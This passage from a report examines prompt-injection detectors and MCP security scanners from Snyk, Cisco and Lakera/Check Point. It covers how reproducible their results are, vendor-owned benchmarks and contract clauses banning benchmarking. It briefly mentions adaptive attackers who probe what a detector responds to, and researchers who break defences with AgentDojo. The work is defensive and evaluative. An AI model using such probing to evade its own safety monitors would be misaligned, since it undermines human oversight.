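A tool's code can stay open while the analysis researchers rely on runs on a company's servers. Agent Scan does some checks on the user's computer, but it sends tool names, descriptions and skills to Snyk for analysis. Users need a Snyk account to run a scan. If a researcher scans 100 MCP servers today and repeats the scan next year with the same version of the program, the results may differ because Snyk has changed its service, and the researcher would have no way to restore the earlier service.

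Larger studies need Snyk's cooperation. Snyk treats large-scale scanning through its standard service as abuse and blocks accounts that do it, although it offers a separate service for people who want to include results in their own projects. Such limits are reasonable for a free service that costs money to run, but they also let Snyk decide who may use its tool to survey thousands of MCP servers.

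Snyk accepts bug reports for Agent Scan but not outside contributions. Because the licence is open, anyone can still copy and change the program. It has a setting for using a different analysis server, so another group could build one, but that group would have to develop its own detection methods.

Guardrails can run entirely on the user's own computer, so a researcher can save one version and get the same results from its rules years later. But nobody seems to be updating Guardrails for new attacks.

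Cisco's MCP Scanner is a partial compromise. It has three detection engines that can run separately or together: text-matching rules, a check by a language model, and a connection to AI Defense, Cisco's closed service. A researcher could publish a repeatable result from the text-matching rules and report the AI Defense result separately, with the date of the test. Other companies could copy this arrangement without giving away their best detector.

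### Vendors that write the tests

Companies that sell defences also publish many of the tests for them. Lakera created PINT, a benchmark for injection detectors, and Check Point now owns it. F5, which bought the guardrail company CalypsoAI, publishes rankings of how secure different models are. A benchmark's owner can choose which attacks to include, when to update them and whether to keep the benchmark going, and these choices can affect its own product's score.

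The Lakera announcement claimed that the product detects more than 98% of attacks with fewer than 0.5% false positives, according to SalesTechStar's *Check Point Acquires Lakera to Deliver End-to-End AI Security for Enterprises*. Waibl and colleagues measured a 95.6% detection rate and a 14.4% false positive rate on prompt injection. On a million harmless messages, the announcement's rate would produce fewer than 5,000 false alarms, and the rate Waibl and colleagues measured would produce about 144,000. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because Waibl and colleagues used different examples, and perhaps a different version or threshold. A buyer can't choose between them without knowing what Lakera tested. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Lakera Guard* had no benchmark results for the product in August 2026.

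A benchmark can be good even if its makers have a commercial interest. Half of AgentDojo's authors worked at Invariant Labs, and other researchers have used it to break many kinds of defences because they had the tasks and scoring code and could add their own attacks. A vendor's ownership of a benchmark matters less when it publishes that much than when it publishes only a ranking, which readers have to take on trust.

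### Contracts that forbid testing

Some contracts bar customers from producing their own test results. The terms of service that Snyk (2026) issued on 18 September prohibit customers from using its services to "perform any benchmarking activities on the Applications or any third-party applications". The ban covers running tests as well as publishing the results, including on free versions and trials. Snyk treats any violation as a material breach, which usually gives a company grounds to end a contract.

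Snyk's August agreement for business customers (2026) contains the same ban, but it lets customers test a product internally during a trial to decide whether it suits them. The agreement doesn't define "benchmarking". A hospital that counts false alarms on its own systems is probably evaluating the product, but comparing it with two rivals may count as benchmarking. The ban may not apply to Agent Scan, which has its own terms of use.

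Check Point's general cloud terms have no explicit ban on benchmarks among their restrictions, but other clauses could get in a tester's way:

| | Snyk's business agreement | Check Point's cloud terms |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Forbidden | Not mentioned among the restrictions |
| Finding out how the product works | No reverse engineering | No attempts to discover "underlying ideas or algorithms" |
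| Hiring outside testers | Contractors may use the service for the customer, but third parties may not use a trial | Customers may not let others use the service |
| Wrong results | No liability for false positives or missed problems | Service provided "as is", with damages limited to the licence fee |

An adaptive attacker tries to work out what a detector responds to, which could easily count as discovering the detector's underlying ideas. Check Point might never enforce the clause against a customer's security team, but a cautious lawyer could still advise the team not to attempt such an attack.

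Snyk's agreement also bars customers from uploading sensitive or regulated data, "such as health or financial information". Even with Snyk's permission to run a test, a hospital would therefore have to use invented patient messages instead of real ones.

Vendors have some good reasons for terms that restrict testing. A badly configured test can make a sound product look useless, and a competitor may publish only the comparisons it wins. Heavy automated testing can also slow a service for other customers. A vendor could address most of these problems by limiting the volume of requests and requiring testers to publish their settings.

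Courts haven't always accepted restrictions on publishing test results. In 2003 a New York court ruled that Network Associates, then the maker of McAfee antivirus software, couldn't prevent users and publications from releasing them. eWeek's *Score One for Benchmarks* welcomed the decision and noted that large publishers had mostly ignored such terms, while smaller ones and hobbyists had often given in. The ruling doesn't settle whether a company can forbid the test itself in a contract negotiated with another business.

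A customer can avoid a dispute over testing and publication by adding a sentence to the contract before signing: "The customer and its contractors may test the service, compare it with other products and publish the results, after giving the vendor 30 days to respond." A second sentence should make that permission binding on any company that later buys the vendor.
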